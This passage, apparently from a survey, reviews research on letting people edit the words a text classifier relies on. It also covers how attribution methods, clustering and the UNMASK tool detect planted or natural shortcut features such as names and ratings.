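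They measured how informative a word *w* is by its information gain, the amount by which knowing whether a text contains the word reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*:

$$IG(w) = H(Y) - P(w)\,H(Y \mid w) - P(\bar w)\,H(Y \mid \bar w), \qquad H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y .$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the share of texts that contain the word, *P*(*w̄*) is the share that do not, and *H* is the uncertainty in bits. If two labels are equally common, a word whose presence or absence determines the label of every text has a gain of 1 bit, and a word that occurs equally often under both labels has a gain of 0.

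The participants picked 65% of the 20 most informative words, and 58% of the words they picked were among those 20. A support vector machine trained on 50 labelled texts picked 38% of the 20 words, and 35% of its picks were among them. Judging a word took people 2.8 seconds on average, while labelling a text took 14.3 seconds.

Raghavan and colleagues also measured how much a perfect choice of words could help. They used an "oracle", a program that picked the most informative words using all the labels. A classifier trained on seven labelled posts had an average F1 score across the 20 newsgroups of 0.07 with all the words and 0.22 with the oracle's best selection. With 22 posts, the scores were 0.21 and 0.29. These gains are optimistic estimates because the researchers chose the number of words that gave the best score for each newsgroup.

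Information gain is also a poor measure of whether someone can spot spurious words. If atheism and Christianity were equally common labels, the header word "Posting" would have an information gain of about 0.25 bits, based on the frequencies given earlier, which is high for a single word. A participant who sensibly rejected "Posting" would lose marks for missing an informative word.

For *End-User Feature Labeling* (2013), Das, Moore and colleagues recruited 43 people with no background in machine learning. Each had twelve minutes to read 24 posts from four newsgroups, on computer hardware, items for sale, medicine and space, and highlight whatever seemed typical of each group. They highlighted about 32 words or phrases each, with an average information gain of 0.035, compared with 0.078 for the words an oracle chose.

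The oracle's top word for medicine was "writes", which no participant highlighted. Newsgroup posts often use "writes" to introduce a quotation, so it probably reflects how people replied to each other more than it reflects medicine. The participants' lower score may therefore be partly due to good judgement. The oracle also had an unfair advantage, because it calculated information gain over the whole collection, including the texts used for testing.

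Das and colleagues then trained several kinds of classifier with the participants' words. The scores were up to about 10 percentage points lower than with the oracle's words, but each classifier did significantly better than the same kind without word feedback, provided it used everything the participants had highlighted. The researchers conclude that this kind of feedback is "both viable and effective". The test posts came from the same newsgroups as the training posts, so the experiment does not show whether the chosen words would help on text from other sources.

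About 40% of the highlighted features were not single words in the classifier's vocabulary. They included phrases such as "space shuttle" and combinations such as "cold" with "flu". When Das and colleagues left these out, the support vector machine no longer did significantly better than without feedback, though the other two methods still did. A list of single words, like XMD's, would not let people give this feedback.

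### How EluciDebug's Naive Bayes classifier applies an edit

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested EluciDebug, the e-mail-style program mentioned earlier, with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Its classifier also started with very few examples, five posts about hockey and five about baseball, and participants had 1,185 unlabelled posts to explore. For 30 minutes, 37 participants could only label posts, while the other 40 could also add words, remove them and change their importance.

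Removing a word takes it out of the classifier's vocabulary. Changing its importance works through the formula that Naive Bayes uses to estimate how likely word *w* is in class *c*:

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_v p_{vc} + \sum_v F_{vc}} .$$

*F*_wc is the number of times the word occurs in the training texts of that class, and the sums run over all words *v* in the vocabulary. *p*_wc is normally 1, which in effect adds one imaginary occurrence of every word to each class, so that a word missing from a class doesn't have a likelihood of 0. When a user drags a word's bar upwards, EluciDebug increases *p*_wc, which in effect adds more imaginary occurrences of that word.

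Suppose "puck" occurs 3 times in the hockey posts, the vocabulary has 10 words, and those words occur 40 times in total. The likelihood of "puck" is (1 + 3) / (10 + 40) = 0.08. If the user raises *p* for "puck" from 1 to 5, the likelihood becomes (5 + 3) / (14 + 40), or about 0.148.

The effect of this edit would shrink as the user labelled more posts. With ten times as many occurrences of every word, raising *p* to 5 would increase the likelihood only from 0.076 to 0.085. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing the imaginary occurrences in proportion to the real ones. In the example, *p* for "puck" rises to 50 and the sum of all the imaginary occurrences to 140, so the likelihood stays at (50 + 30) / (140 + 400), or about 0.148.

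The participants who could edit words finished with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the others. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 8.2, including 7.4 of the 10 words the program had started with. Each of their actions improved the F1 score by 0.34 percentage points, about twice as much as each action in the group that only labelled posts.

But EluciDebug had put both groups at a disadvantage by limiting the classifier to ten words at first. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on the same participants' labels, using every word in the labelled posts and none of the word edits. The group that only labelled posts now scored 0.94, and the group that could edit words scored 0.87. Participants in the first group had labelled 182 posts each, compared with 47 in the second. After the same number of actions, the first group never scored higher than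 the second.

The 0.87 is also slightly higher than the 0.85 the second group achieved with its edits, so letting the classifier use all the words helped this group at least as much as editing a short list. EluciDebug's result supports word edits when the vocabulary is small and labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that such edits improve an ordinary classifier that already uses every word.

### When removing words did not help

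*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) describes an experiment on film reviews that was closer to what an XMD user does when removing words from a trained classifier. The 25 participants were students and researchers who had studied machine learning or built machine learning models. Each participant edited a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) trained on 400 reviews.

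The participants judged the 56 words and phrases with the highest information gain, one at a time. For each one, the screen showed ten short extracts from reviews and the classifier's F1 score on 100 other reviews, with and without that word or phrase. If a participant chose "not relevant", the program removed it from all reviews and retrained the classifier before showing the next one. The final test used another 2,500 reviews from the same collection, which the participants never saw.

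On average, participants removed 28.3 of the 56 items. The F1 score on the 100 reviews used to calculate the running score rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but the score on the final test fell from 0.774 to 0.763.

Wu and colleagues report that the fall on the final test was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23) and that the 95% confidence interval included zero. But they also report an average change of −0.011 and a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 participants. The usual calculation from those figures gives an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero, so the small loss may be real. Either way, there is no sign of an average gain, though some participants improved their classifiers.

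The participants may have had too little control over the classifier to improve it. It started with about 6,460 features, including phrases of two and three words, and each decision removed only one. If someone removed "best", for example, the classifier could still use substitutes like those described earlier, such as "the best" or "best film".

Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations to test whether the result depended on the set-up. They varied the texts (film reviews, tweets and e-mails), the amount of data, the kind of classifier and the strength of the ordinary training penalty that discourages complicated models. Some simulated users judged words by how emotional they were, some by the running F1 score, and some by both. The simulated users deleted features, replaced words with longer phrases, or focused on correcting particular misclassified texts. Each run continued until the simulated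 user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so fatigue could not explain a poor result.

None of the three ways of judging words or the three ways of editing changed the final score significantly on average. Scores rose slightly on film reviews and fell on tweets and e-mails. Editing tended to help when the researchers had a total of 500 texts for training and the running score, but to hurt when they had 5,000. It also helped some classifiers that an extreme training penalty had made very poor, but they remained worse than ordinary unedited classifiers.

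### Switching off learned features with FIND

FIND lets people remove a pattern that a neural network has learned to detect, which may be a group of phrases rather than one word. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used it on small convolutional networks. Each network had 30 filters, which gave a number to every phrase of two, three or four words in a text. A filter passed on only its highest number, called a feature, so each feature's value in a text came from a single phrase.

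To show people what a feature detects, FIND collects the phrases that produced its value in the training texts and draws them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher values. One cloud, for example, contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". For other kinds of network, FIND can find the important words with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a unit's value among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

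$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} R_k .$$

*R*_k is the amount to divide and *z*_jk is the contribution of input *j*. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 and the unit has 2 to divide, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the words.

The last layer of the network turns the 30 features into probabilities for the labels. It multiplies the list of features **f** by a table of weights **W** and adds a constant **b** for each label. FIND adds a second table **Q**, the masking matrix, of the same size as **W**:

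$$\mathbf p = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl((\mathbf W \odot \mathbf Q)\,\mathbf f + \mathbf b\bigr).$$

The operator ⊙ multiplies each weight by the entry in the same position of **Q**, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. All entries of **Q** start at 1. When people reject a feature, FIND sets its column to 0, so the feature can no longer affect any label. FIND then keeps the filters fixed and retrains only the last layer on the original texts.

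Suppose one feature detects religious language and another detects the name "Keith", and both have a value of 1. The religious feature adds 1.5 to the score for Christianity and 0.5 to the score for atheism, while the name feature adds 2 to the score for atheism only. Christianity then scores 1.5 and atheism 2.5, which gives atheism a probability of about 73%. Switching off the name feature reduces the score for atheism to 0.5 and its probability to about 27%, even before retraining. Like a word-wide mark, this change applies to every text, but it also removes the feature's response to any other phrase it detects.

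**Can people judge word clouds?** The first of three experiments tested this with restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative, and product reviews in four categories. Ten crowd workers rated each feature by saying which label its cloud suggested, and a feature scored well if their answers matched how the network used it. The researchers then switched off ten features at a time. These are the resulting macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of the labels:

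| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten highest rated | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten lowest rated | 0.743 | 0.821 |

Switching off the highest-rated features hurt performance the most, so people's judgements matched the features' usefulness fairly well. Switching off the lowest-rated ones helped slightly with restaurant reviews and hurt slightly with products. The networks were trained on only 500 and 100 texts, so some of their features could be poor.

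The same approach failed on LSTMs, networks that read a text in sequence. With restaurant reviews, switching off the ten highest-rated features lowered the macro-F1 score only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.785. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues think the word clouds may not have shown what these features did.

**Gender bias.** The next experiment used classifiers that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses' and abusive tweets from harmless ones. Crowd workers decided which label each word cloud suggested, and were told not to treat gender words as evidence. FIND switched off a feature unless most workers chose the label the network used it for. Another annotator then applied a stricter rule, rejecting every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, even if they also contained useful words.

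The researchers measured bias with the same sum of differences in error rates that Liu and Avci used, here comparing texts that mention men and texts that mention women. Lower values are better in both gap columns:

| Task and who judged | Features off | False positive gap | False negative gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biographies, no correction | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd workers | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
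| Biographies, strict annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Tweets, no correction | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Tweets, crowd workers | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Tweets, strict annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd workers greatly reduced the bias in the biography classifier but made the tweet classifier more biased. In both cases they tended to keep features that mixed gender with something relevant, such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". The strict rule reduced both gaps for both classifiers, but it lowered macro-F1 by four points on the tweets. On another collection of abusive comments, the rule left the false positive gap nearly unchanged.

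Only the strict annotator's tweet results fit Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's view that FIND handles glaring faults well. A fault that is obvious to someone looking for it can still be hard to remove if the network detects it together with real evidence.

**New sources.** In the last experiment, the researchers trained networks on posts about atheism and Christianity and on clothing reviews, then tested them on other collections. For the posts, the crowd workers switched off an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. The network had relied on names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider" to recognise atheism, although the researchers had already removed headers and footers. Macro-F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages about religion that Ribeiro and colleagues collected, but fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts.

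The clothes reviews contained subtler clues. One of the six features that the workers switched off detected phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews because parents described how much a child liked something. After the correction, the macro-F1 score on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701, and accuracy on reviews of mixed products from 79.2% to 79.7%. Most of the network's features were already relevant, so there was less to gain than with the names.

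FIND takes a lot of work with larger models. The standard version of BERT has 768 features before its last layer, more than 25 times as many as these networks have.

### Why the results look contradictory

These studies disagree partly because their test texts came from different sources. The table shows the change in percentage points after people removed words or features. The figures for Ribeiro and colleagues are the accuracies given earlier for the manually cleaned classifier, and the others are F1 scores.

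| What people corrected | Texts from the same source | Texts from another source |
|---|---:|---:|
| Film reviews (Wu and colleagues) | −1.1 | not tested |
| Religion posts (FIND) | −2.5 | +6.8 |
| Clothes reviews (FIND) | −0.6 | +0.6 on music reviews |
| Religion posts (Ribeiro and colleagues) | −5.4 | +11.7 |

All four scores fell on texts from the same source as the training texts, where spurious words still predict the right label. The three corrections tested on texts from other sources improved the classifier there. The three rounds of deletion by Ribeiro and colleagues' crowd workers also improved accuracy on the religion web pages. Wu and colleagues' participants may have removed words that would have misled the classifier on other reviews, but their test could not have detected the resulting improvement.

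The source of the test texts is probably only part of the explanation. FIND's gain with clothes reviews was small even on texts from other sources, so sentiment classifiers may have fewer misleading words to remove than classifiers trained on newsgroup posts. Wu and colleagues' participants might also have gained little on reviews from other sources.

Another difference is that these participants saw a running F1 score, which could have tempted them to fit the classifier to the 100 reviews used to compute it. That score rose while performance on the final test fell, which is typical of such overfitting. But simulated users who ignored the score and judged words only by their emotional strength did not improve the classifiers either. Hiding the score might therefore prevent some bad decisions without making word removal useful on the same kind of text.

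Das and colleagues and Kulesza and colleagues found gains on texts from the same source as the training texts, but they started with only 24 and 10 labelled texts. With so little data, a person who knows that "puck" is about hockey can add information the classifier has not yet learned. Wu and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern at a larger scale, with gains at 500 texts and losses at 5,000. Much of the gain in the studies with few texts also came from adding useful words, which is a different task from finding and removing spurious ones.

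The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a classifier has plenty of training data, making it ignore "Spielberg" will probably improve its scores on reviews from elsewhere, but not on more reviews from the same website. The size of the improvement depends on how much the classifier relied on the name.

### How people misjudge words

People judge a word mainly by its meaning, even when they have evidence of how the classifier uses it. Wu and colleagues tested this by asking 100 crowd workers whether 56 words were relevant to the sentiment of film reviews. The workers thought they were helping a real classifier, but the researchers had invented its scores so that some contradicted common sense. For instance, "amazing" appeared to reduce the score from 94 to 52.

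From the answers, the researchers estimated the log-odds that a worker would call a word relevant:

$$-1.301 + 1.061\,\Delta S + 3.464\,|P| - 0.621\,\Delta S\,|P| .$$

Δ*S* is the advantage of keeping the word according to the displayed scores, and |*P*| is the strength of the word's positive or negative meaning according to a dictionary. If both are scaled so that 1 is the strongest value, a neutral word with no score advantage has a 21% chance of being called relevant. A strong score advantage raises this to 44%, while a strongly emotional meaning with no score advantage raises it to 90%.

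The 25 people with machine learning experience weighed the evidence in almost the same way as the other group, so expertise does not seem to have changed how people judged individual words. They were, however, more consistent with one another. Both groups took longer to decide when a word's meaning and score conflicted, so a program could treat a slow decision as a sign that the user needs more information about the word.

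A word's meaning often shows whether a classifier should count it, but only weakly predicts how much the word will help. In Das and colleagues' study, participants chose words more closely related to the newsgroups' topics than those the oracle chose, according to a database of common-sense associations. Yet relatedness explained only about 4% of the variation in information gain.

A word can also predict the opposite of what it appears to mean. In a collection full of reviews that say "no problems", the word "problems" could count towards a positive label. A user who sees it near the top of XMD's list might wrongly remove it as an obvious fault. In FIND, some workers thought a word cloud about restaurants suggested praise, but the network used it as evidence of a negative review. It was one of the ten low-rated features, and switching off all ten improved the score slightly, so the workers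 may have been right.

The display can also lead people to repeat the classifier's mistakes. Suppose "Spielberg" occurs four times in positive reviews and never in negative ones, by chance. If the two classes contain equally many words, Naive Bayes with one imaginary occurrence makes the name 5 times as likely in a positive review. A user who sees it listed as a positive word might think of successful films and confirm it. If the program treats the confirmation as four more positive occurrences, the ratio rises to 9. But the user confirmed the word only because of the pattern already in the data, so the classifier has counted the same four occurrences twice.

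Asking people only to remove words avoids this error but does not prevent overfitting. Wu and colleagues' 25 participants could only keep or remove features, and they still improved the running score while the final score fell. The researchers suggest three remedies, which they did not test: treating a user's choices as uncertain advice instead of commands, going back to an earlier version when choices conflict, and calculating the running score in a way that limits how much repeated checks reveal about the texts behind it. XMD's penalty resembles the first remedy, because a small penalty weight lets the training data outweigh a mark.

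Showing more context may sometimes help, but it isn't enough by itself. Wu and colleagues displayed ten extracts for each word, and most participants reported reading them carefully. However, extracts from the training texts cannot show how people will use a word elsewhere.

### Frustration, trust and effort

People seem to prefer being able to edit words even when the edits do not make a classifier much better. In the EluciDebug experiment, participants who could see and edit the words rated the program's helpfulness at 4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3 for those who could only label posts. The researchers found no evidence that the extra controls made the task feel more demanding.

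Several participants who could only label posts found the program annoying because they did not know how it made its predictions. One complained that there was "no way to highlight key words/terms", which the other group could do. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that people would also be frustrated if they could see the mistakes in an explanation but not correct them. No group in their experiment saw explanations without being able to edit the words, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of seeing the words from the benefit of changing them.

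The participants who saw explanations also scored higher on a test of how the classifier worked (15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4). Most of the difference came from questions about words that had no obvious connection with the topic but still affected the prediction. However, only this group could see a list of the important words during the test, so they may have read some answers from it. They scored just 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the other influence on the predictions, the number of posts in each folder.

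Trust in the program's feedback varied. Wu and colleagues' crowd workers rated the importance of the displayed scores at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and those who thought the scores more accurate tended to consider them more important. The participants with machine learning experience rated the scores' importance at only 2.0, although they saw scores from a real classifier and the crowd workers saw invented ones.

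Word controls can also distract people from labelling, which can be more useful. Of the 40 people who could edit words in EluciDebug, three labelled no posts. The group labelled 47 posts on average, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. Those extra labels eventually produced the better classifier, once it could use every word, so Kulesza and colleagues recommend that such programs also tell users how valuable labelling can be.

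## Tests of whether the word list reveals a planted shortcut

A person can mark only the words that the display shows. If "Spielberg" is 900th in XMD's list, hardly anyone will scroll down to it, even if the classifier relies heavily on the name. With ordinary data, it is hard to check whether the list ranks such words too low, because nobody knows for certain which words the classifier relies on. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They add a word or pattern that determines the label in some of the training texts, confirm that the classifier has learned it, and check whether the attribution scores rank it near the top.

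### Three kinds of planted shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran such a test on text classifiers. They begin with a film review that mentions "eastwood", using four methods to score the words for the same BERT classifier. One method gave the name the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle.

For the test, they invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", and planted three kinds of shortcut:

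- Single token: a text with "#0" has label 0, and a text with "#1" has label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

Real shortcuts can also consist of several words, such as "7 out of 10" in a film review, where the "7" alone means little. According to Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, that phrase is enough for some classifiers to call the review positive, even if someone rewrites the rest as negative.

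Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They copied some of the texts, inserted the shortcut tokens at random positions and set the copies' labels to match. The copies made each training set 20% larger. For the shortcuts with several tokens, they also inserted individual tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no single token determined the label.

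They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, classifiers trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important words in those texts, so a good method should rank them first.

### The best scoring method depends on the classifier

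If the shortcut has *k* tokens, the test measures precision, the share of the *k* highest-scoring words in each text that are planted tokens. A method that always finds one token of an ordered pair but never the other has a precision of 0.5.

The methods include input times gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and two simpler scores that use only the gradient: the length of a word's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the mean of its entries. The table shows precision for BERT and for an LSTM, averaged over the three collections. Here, integrated gradients start from a placeholder for a missing word, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

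| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

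Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT but much worse for the LSTM, while input times gradient showed the opposite pattern. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have connections that skip intermediate steps. A method that found single-token shortcuts didn't always find more complicated ones. For the LSTM, input times gradient always found the single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in long film reviews.

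The methods can disagree this much because positive and negative values cancel in some of them. Suppose a word's gradient is (3, −4) and its vector is (4, 3). The gradient's length is 5, so the output is sensitive to the word, but the gradient's mean is only −0.5 and input times gradient is 12 − 12 = 0. In toxic and harmless comments, a person ranking words by BERT's mean-gradient scores would have had to read 48 to 72 words down the list on average to find all the planted tokens. With gradient length, the tokens were in the top one or two.

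For BERT and the single token in short reviews, the precision of integrated gradients ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, depending on the baseline and on whether the method explained the final probability or the number from which the classifier computes it. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped.

XMD may also miss planted words, because it ranks words by gradient methods such as integrated gradients. However, Bastings and colleagues tested rankings within single texts, while XMD averages scores over many. A planted word that a method misses in some texts could still have a high average if the method finds it in others. Gradient length could not fully replace these methods, because it is never negative and so doesn't show which label a word supports. The results also come from only one training run per classifier.

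### Shortcuts that look like ordinary words

A user who saw "#0" in a list would immediately recognise it as a fault. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that planted shortcuts should look natural. They criticise an earlier data set in which researchers inserted "text" into positive sentences and "video" into negative ones at random positions. This made the sentences ungrammatical, so readers could spot the pattern without any explanation of the classifier.

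Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative review containing "movie" from a collection of film reviews. The remaining sentences were all genuine, but "movie" now occurred only in positive ones. A BERT classifier trained on them correctly labelled only 47.5% of the test reviews containing "movie", about the same as guessing, although the word affected fewer than 3.3% of the reviews.

They describe a planted word by its coverage, the share of texts that contain it, and its productivity, the largest share of those texts that have the same label:

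$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X^d|}{|X|}, \qquad \text{productivity} = \max_c \frac{|\{x \in X^d : y = c\}|}{|X^d|}.$$

*X* is the whole collection, and *X*^d is the part that contains the word. If 300 of 10,000 reviews contain a word and 270 of those are positive, the word has a coverage of 3% and a productivity of 0.9. The classifier may not learn the shortcut if either is too low.

Low coverage also makes a shortcut hard to find by inspecting single texts. Idahl and colleagues point out that many experiments show people only texts that contain the fault, which makes the search look easier than it is. If 3.3% of texts contain "movie", someone picking texts at random must read about 30 on average to find one, and there is about an even chance that none of the first 20 will contain the word. Reading 30 would take half an hour at the pace of the students who marked texts in XMD, and even then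 one example might not reveal the pattern.

A ranked list handles this case better. XMD averages a word's score only over the texts that contain it, so "movie" does not rank lower just for being rare. Idahl and colleagues propose a benchmark and do not compare the two ways of searching, so they do not measure how much time a list would save.

### What averaging does to the list

Averaging can hide a word that occurs often but matters only occasionally. Suppose "3" occurs in 500 restaurant reviews. In 495 it appears in phrases like "3 courses" and scores 0, and in the other 5 it appears in a rating such as "3/10" and scores 0.9. Its average is 5 × 0.9 / 500 = 0.009. If "dinner" scores 0.02 in each of 500 reviews, it ranks above "3" despite never having a noticeable effect.

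| Rule for ranking words | "3" | "dinner" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| Square root of summed absolute scores | 2.12 | 3.16 |
| Highest score in any text | 0.900 | 0.020 |

Ribeiro and colleagues' summing rule doesn't solve this problem, because many tiny scores add up. Ranking by the highest score solves it, but one unreliable score in one text can then put a harmless word at the top of the list. The token-in-context shortcut has the same structure as the rating, since the planted token also occurs in texts where it has no bearing on the label.

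A word's scores can cancel out when they are averaged across posts with opposite predicted labels. Suppose "muslims" scores 0.6 in 100 posts that the classifier labels "hate" and −0.5 in 100 that it labels "not hate". The average is 0.05, which would put the word far down the list.

The result is worse when most posts are harmless, as they are in hate speech collections. With 20 posts in the first group and 180 in the second, the average is

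$$\frac{20 \times 0.6 + 180 \times (-0.5)}{200} = -0.39,$$

and "muslims" sinks to the bottom. Measuring every score as support for "hate" would turn −0.5 into 0.5 and raise the average to 0.51. A word such as "no", which pushes towards different labels in different contexts, would still cancel, so ranking it fairly would require averaging absolute scores. Gradient length avoids cancellation because it has no negative values.

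Cancellation evidently doesn't always hide important words. In Lee and colleagues' example, "muslims" is at the top of XMD's list. A careful user could also check the bottom, but words whose scores cancel to nearly 0 would be somewhere in the middle.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who, unlike someone checking for group names, do not know what to look for. All their results are on images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images the classifier had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class.

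The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. On images with the tag, the maps for classifiers that used it scored between 0.47 and 0.88 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. The maps for classifiers that did not use the tag scored almost as high, between 0.41 and 0.81, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a classifier used it. All the methods performed poorly on the blur, which affects the whole background.

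A heat map can highlight a tag only in an image that has one, so a user who opens the wrong images may see nothing suspicious. XMD's list partly avoids this problem because it draws on all the training texts, including those with the shortcut. False alarms could occur with words as well as images. A shortcut spread over a whole text, such as its length or style, resembles the blur in some ways.

In one experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. When participants saw no explanations, they gave classifiers that relied on a planted shortcut a median rating of 4. When they saw heat maps from a gradient method, the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts, such as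 stripes, clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2.

Words are easier to interpret than patches of colour, so people might be better at spotting shortcuts in a text classifier. The conclusion is also disputed for images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

### Grouping texts by their important words

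A ranked word list covers every text but leaves out the context in which each word appears. Reading a single text supplies that context, but the text may not be typical. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) combines the two approaches by grouping texts in which the classifier relies on similar words.

Their method scores each word by gradient length, because Bastings and colleagues had found this measure best for BERT. It represents each text as a vector with one entry for every word in the model's vocabulary. If a word occurs several times, its entry holds the score with the largest absolute value. The method usually keeps only the five highest scores, sets the rest to 0 and scales the vector to a standard length. Ordinary clustering software can then group similar texts.

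Ebert and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a planted token-in-context shortcut. They took the test reviews that a BERT classifier had given the same label and divided them into three clusters. One cluster contained all 227 reviews with the shortcut and no others. Clustering by BERT's internal summary of each review worked equally well, so this test alone doesn't show that attribution scores are needed.

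Clustering reviews by the words that mattered most to the classifier can reveal a shortcut that occurs naturally. At least 12% of the long film reviews in the IMDB collection contain a numerical rating. Among 2,500 reviews that BERT had labelled negative, Ebert and colleagues found a cluster whose most important terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in this cluster, which included half of the 245 reviews with ratings. Clustering by BERT's internal summaries produced no such group, and only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had ratings. Integrated gradients also performed poorly. Most of the rated reviews that the successful method missed had at most one digit among their five most important terms.

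This grouping solves the problem with "3" in the restaurant example, since the few reviews where the number matters can form their own cluster. A user can open some of those reviews and see that the numbers are ratings. Grouping can also separate the contexts in which a word appears. Among 487 Wikipedia comments that mention "gay", some clusters contained harmless comments in which words such as "sexuality" and "LGBT" also had high scores. Ebert and colleagues suggest that anyone adding harmless examples of the word should choose other contexts, because the classifier already handles the ones in these clusters well.

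The user can also start from one puzzling prediction and look up training texts with similar important words. BERT labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic, and the most similar training comments used "pee" in insults. The researchers found 28 of 200 misclassified comments surprising. With this search they found a possible reason for 22 of the 28, compared with 20 for a simpler search based on word statistics. They admit that such judgements are subjective.

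Averaging the lists over all toxic training comments gives a ranking of words like the one XMD produces. Inserting one of the top ten words into harmless comments raised the estimated probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. Ten words chosen for their statistical association with toxic comments raised it by 31 points, and words from a prepared list of identity terms raised it by 6. The ranking identifies influential words, but the method ignores word order, text length and a word's position, so it would not reveal shortcuts based on those.

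### UNMASK searches for shortcuts automatically

Some tests can reveal that a data set contains shortcuts without identifying the words responsible. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a classifier to judge how two sentences are related while showing it only the second one. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 89.4% for a classifier that saw both sentences. Something in the second sentences therefore gave away the label.

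Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program that names possible shortcuts and tests whether a classifier uses them:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program removes duplicates, repairs faulty code and keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
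3. It looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different label. If the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last test.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the true label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.

For each edited text, the program calculates

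$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}}),$$

where *y* is the label associated with the pattern. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.72, Δ*p* is −8 percentage points. UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average fall is more than 3 points and statistically significant.

For natural language inference, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns in sentence pairs, and the program selected ten. BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The changes appear to be for BERT.

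| Pattern | Odds ratio | Change in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

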